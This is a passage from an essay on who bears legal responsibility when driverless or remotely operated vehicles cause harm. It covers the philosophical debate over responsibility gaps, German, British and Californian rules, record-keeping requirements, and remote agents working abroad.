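Philosophers have worried more about the third version of the crash, in which there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that such cases will become more common as machines learn. On his account, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and influence it to some degree. A learning machine acts on rules that its maker did not write and that neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict. When it does harm, nobody has had enough control to deserve the blame, so society has to give up these machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

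Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), divide this into four problems:

- Nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- Nobody can explain to the people affected why it happened.
- Public bodies cannot get an explanation from those in charge.
- The people who build and use the system don't realise that preventing harm is their job.

They think that complicated organisations, as well as learning machines, can cause these gaps. Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to people, such as a cyclist's safety. At least one person must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. The second version of the crash may fail the second condition if the agent trusts the software to catch her mistakes while its designers trust her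 to catch theirs.

Daniel Tigard replies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible has always involved more than blame. People can demand that a company explain itself and change its product even if nobody foresaw the harm. Peter Königs (2022) doubts that such a gap is a serious problem even where it exists. Some accidents have no culprit, and the law can still compensate the victims.

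Matthias's critics have the stronger argument about driverless taxis. A company normally trains and tests its driving software before releasing it, so the software doesn't rewrite itself on the road. Waymo, for instance, says that with every software release it checks that its cars refuse unsafe suggestions. A company can't predict each mistake, but it can estimate how many to expect, as Cruise did after its car dragged a pedestrian in 2023. That is enough to make it fair for the company to pay. There may still be nobody to punish, as when a sound tyre bursts without warning. Matthias's argument fits a home robot better if the robot keeps adapting to its owner's kitchen, because neither the maker nor the owner knows exactly what it has learned.

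### Germany's keeper and remote driver

Under German law, a vehicle's keeper (*Halter*) is whoever runs it at their own expense, which in a fleet is usually the company. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the research service of the German parliament, explain that the keeper must pay for injuries and damage even without being at fault. The keeper escapes liability only in cases of force majeure, which normally doesn't include a fault in the vehicle's automation. A driver is liable only if at fault, but the law presumes fault unless the driver disproves it.

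In 2021 Germany changed its road traffic act to allow vehicles without a driver in approved areas. Each vehicle needs a Technical Supervision (*Technische Aufsicht*), which the law defines as a natural person. This person can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must reach a minimal risk condition by itself if the link fails. An ordinance published by Verkehrslexikon sets separate duties for the maker, the keeper and the Technical Supervision.

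Kleemann and Arzt (2021) observe in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that Germany's law on autonomous driving mainly makes vehicle keepers responsible, not drivers. They say a private person could hardly fulfil the keeper's duties. This would be a problem if similar rules applied to people who buy home robots, though it isn't one for a taxi company.

In the second version of the crash, the keeper would therefore pay the cyclist. The agent would not count as a driver, so if the cyclist also sued her, he would have to prove that she was negligent. Her mistake alone should not have caused the crash, because the vehicle was also required to reject a dangerous manoeuvre.

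The German *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, governs remote driving from December 2025 to November 2030. The remote driver is legally the driver for as long as she steers the vehicle or is obliged to, so she remains the driver if she leaves the controls when she should be steering. She must be at least 21, have an employment contract with the vehicle's keeper, and pass a breath test before her shift.

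The remote driver may drive only one vehicle at a time. In *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, the law firm CMS interprets this as allowing her to watch several vehicles as long as she steers only one. CMS also notes that the maker of the remote-driving equipment remains liable under ordinary product liability law.

The ordinance also helps to settle who is to blame for delay. The picture and command delays may total at most 0.2 seconds under normal conditions. Above that, the workstation must warn the driver and display a lower speed limit. The new limit is 0.2*v*/*L*, where *v* is the original speed and *L* is the actual delay in seconds, so the vehicle travels no further during the longer delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds at its original speed. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.25 seconds lowers the limit to 40 km/h. The research car in Luxembourg had a delay of about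 0.23 seconds, not counting its steering mechanism, so it would have had to slow from 50 to about 44 km/h.

The 0.8-second delay in the first version of the crash would have lowered the limit from 15 mph to less than 4. If the workstation displayed the lower limit and the driver ignored it, the crash would largely be her fault. If the workstation didn't display it, most of the fault would lie with the company or the equipment maker.

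The vehicle's insurance must also cover the remote driver's liability, so she is unlikely to have to pay the cyclist herself. But a prosecutor could still charge her with causing bodily harm by negligence. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so the company could at most receive a regulatory fine. The driver could therefore become a crumple zone, taking the criminal blame for failures she had little control over.

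### Britain's two companies

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A taxi monitored by a remote driver who is ready to take over immediately therefore doesn't count as driving itself.

If the taxi does drive itself and carries nobody who could take over, two kinds of company share responsibility. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the developer, answers for how the taxi drives. A licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. One company can hold both roles. If a remote agent gives a wrong answer, the licensed operator has to explain it to the regulator.

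The insurer pays the injured person first, under a 2018 act, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Regulators can fine either company or withdraw its permission. Withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information is a crime. Senior managers can also be liable for it, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

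The Act did not create a similar system for remote driving. In February 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales had advised the government that existing law did not clearly prohibit remote driving. It recommended banning remote driving without a safety driver on public roads unless the company had special permission. Under its proposals, a remote driver would be as criminally liable as a driver in the car, but not for things beyond the remote driver's control, such as a failed connection. The company would face regulatory sanctions, or prosecution in serious cases, and victims would be compensated without having to prove fault.

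This comes close to answering both Elish and the objection about care. The driver would still have a good reason to put away the phone, but she would not go to prison because a mobile network failed. Cases between these two are harder. If the picture froze for a second before she noticed, a court would have to decide when she should have stopped.

### A ticket with no box for a robot

California has no single scheme for compensation. Under its Vehicle Code, the operator of an autonomous vehicle is the person in the driver's seat or, if that seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". The operator of a driverless taxi is presumably the company. A person who steers a car remotely probably counts as an ordinary driver, because she has physical control of it.

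In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn. They said they could not issue a ticket because their citation books had no box for "robot". Police can now send the company a notice instead. The notice carries no fine, but the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can use it when deciding whether to restrict the company's permit.

The DMV also revised its rules in 2026 to set separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. It had already begun to supervise this work. Nuro told Markey in a letter that the DMV reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits, and Zoox writes that its training meets the DMV's requirements. These rules help determine who may do the work but don't settle who pays for any harm it causes.

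An injured cyclist in California would have to sue, and usually prove that someone was negligent or that the product was defective. Companies must show they can cover at least $5 million in damages. That protects the cyclist if a company runs out of money, but he may wait years for a verdict if it doesn't settle.

California can also prosecute companies for causing deaths. PG&E, the utility whose substation fire caused the San Francisco blackout, pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire. The court fined it, and nobody went to prison. Federal prosecutors charged Cruise over a false report about its 2023 crash, rather than the crash itself. In 2024 the company admitted filing the false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

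| Rules | Legal driver | Who pays the victim | Who can face prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, driverless | None; one person acts as Technical Supervision | Keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | Negligent individuals |
| Germany, remote driving | Remote driver | Keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | Remote driver and other negligent individuals |
| Britain, driverless | None | Insurer, which can recover the money from others | Companies and senior managers who mislead regulators |
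| Britain, remote driving (2023 advice) | Remote driver | A no-fault scheme | Remote driver; company in serious cases |
| California, driverless | Whoever engages the software, presumably the company | Whoever the victim proves liable | Companies and individuals under general criminal law |

Rules on who is responsible have gone in opposite directions for drones and ships. Under existing American rules for small drones, a remote pilot is responsible for each flight. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed new rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. These would move most of the pilot's duties to the company. An operations supervisor would be accountable for the company's flights, and flight coordinators would oversee individual drones without needing a pilot's certificate.

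By contrast, the IMO's code for autonomous ships, which is voluntary for now, keeps a human master responsible for every ship, although the master may be on shore. Holding her responsible is reasonable if she can slow the ship or refuse to sail. If she has to answer for software that she can neither inspect nor overrule, the code only determines in advance who will take the blame. Part 108 has the opposite weakness, because a coordinator who ignores an alarm may face lighter consequences.

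### What the operator saw, and when

Whichever rule applies, a court has to establish what happened during a few seconds. Witnesses may not be able to help, since even a passenger like Smith could not tell for certain when a person was driving.

Investigators need records of what the cameras captured and what the operator's screen showed, since the two can differ if the video is compressed or freezes. They also need records of what the operator did, when the machine received her command, and what it then did. With these, they could tell whether the agent in the second version of the crash overlooked a cyclist on the screen or was never shown one. In the Austin school bus case, the NTSB could already match the question the car sent and the agent's answer with video of the street.

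The machine and the workstation must also keep the same time. Suppose the workstation recorded that the operator braked at 5.2 seconds past the minute, and the taxi recorded the impact at 5.4. If their clocks can differ by 0.3 seconds, nobody can tell whether she braked before or after the impact.

All seven companies told Senator Markey that they log their remote staff's work, but some gave more detail than others. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool, and links the session to that person's user ID. Tesla logs all remote actions, and Zoox logs all inputs from its staff. Neither company said whether it also keeps the images its staff were viewing.

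May Mobility records its agents' screens, which should show what the agents saw, but it does not keep the raw data from the vehicle after the session. It also deletes its logs at the end of a retention period. None of the companies says how long it keeps its records, which matters because a lawsuit may begin years after a crash.

Germany's ordinance on remote driving is more exact. It lists 15 kinds of data, including the driver's identity, the vehicle's speed, the delay over the link and every command sent to the vehicle. If there is a crash, a near miss or a lost link, the vehicle must save this data from ten seconds before the event to ten seconds after. The company must send it to the Federal Motor Transport Authority without delay, and must also give it to the police or anyone who needs it to make or contest a claim.

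The list omits the video that the remote driver saw, which is serious because German law presumes that she was at fault. The log would show that she braked late, but not that the cyclist was missing from her screen. The ten-second window is also too short for remote assistance, where an agent might give a wrong answer half a minute before the vehicle acts on it.

Cost is a weak reason not to record screens. At five megabits a second, one desk would produce about 54 gigabytes a day, and Waymo's 70 agents just under four terabytes. That is little for a company that stores sensor data from thousands of cars. Privacy is a stronger objection, because the recordings would show passers-by and keep employees under constant surveillance. Companies could address this by deleting uneventful sessions after a few weeks and locking the rest when somebody reports a crash.

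Someone other than the company should then hold a copy of the records. Cruise's false report shows that a company under investigation may not disclose everything, and good records may be the operator's best defence if her employer blames her.

### When the agent is in another country

A court can make full use of these records only if it has jurisdiction over the people in them. Germany therefore requires both the remote driver and the workstation to be in the country. The Law Commission recommended that Britain prohibit remote driving from abroad until it has suitable international agreements. California's Senate Bill 1246 will regulate where remote drivers work, but may not cover assistants.

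If the agent in the second version of the crash works in the Philippines, as about half of Waymo's agents do, the cyclist can still sue the American company. But Waymo uses vendors to oversee its Philippine staff, and a company that does this might argue that the vendor is liable for the agent's mistake. The German ordinance avoids this dispute for remote drivers by requiring the keeper to employ them directly.

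Questioning or prosecuting the agent would be harder. An American court can't order a foreign citizen abroad to testify, and would normally have to ask the authorities there for help. The extradition treaty between the United States and the Philippines covers only offences that both countries punish with more than a year in prison, which probably excludes most wrong answers from an agent. Waymo's crash response team, which documents crashes, works entirely in the United States, so its members are easier to reach than an agent abroad who may have helped cause a crash.

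Distance between American states causes fewer problems. A Texas court can use well-established procedures to reach an agent in Michigan, and a state can usually prosecute someone whose actions elsewhere caused harm within its borders.

A ban on foreign agents would solve the problem, but a regulator could achieve most of the same result by attaching conditions to the company's permit. It could require the company to accept liability for its agents' answers wherever they work, keep the records in the country where the cars drive, and make agents available to investigators by video. A foreign agent might still escape prosecution, but the company would pay the victim, and investigators could question the person who gave the answer.
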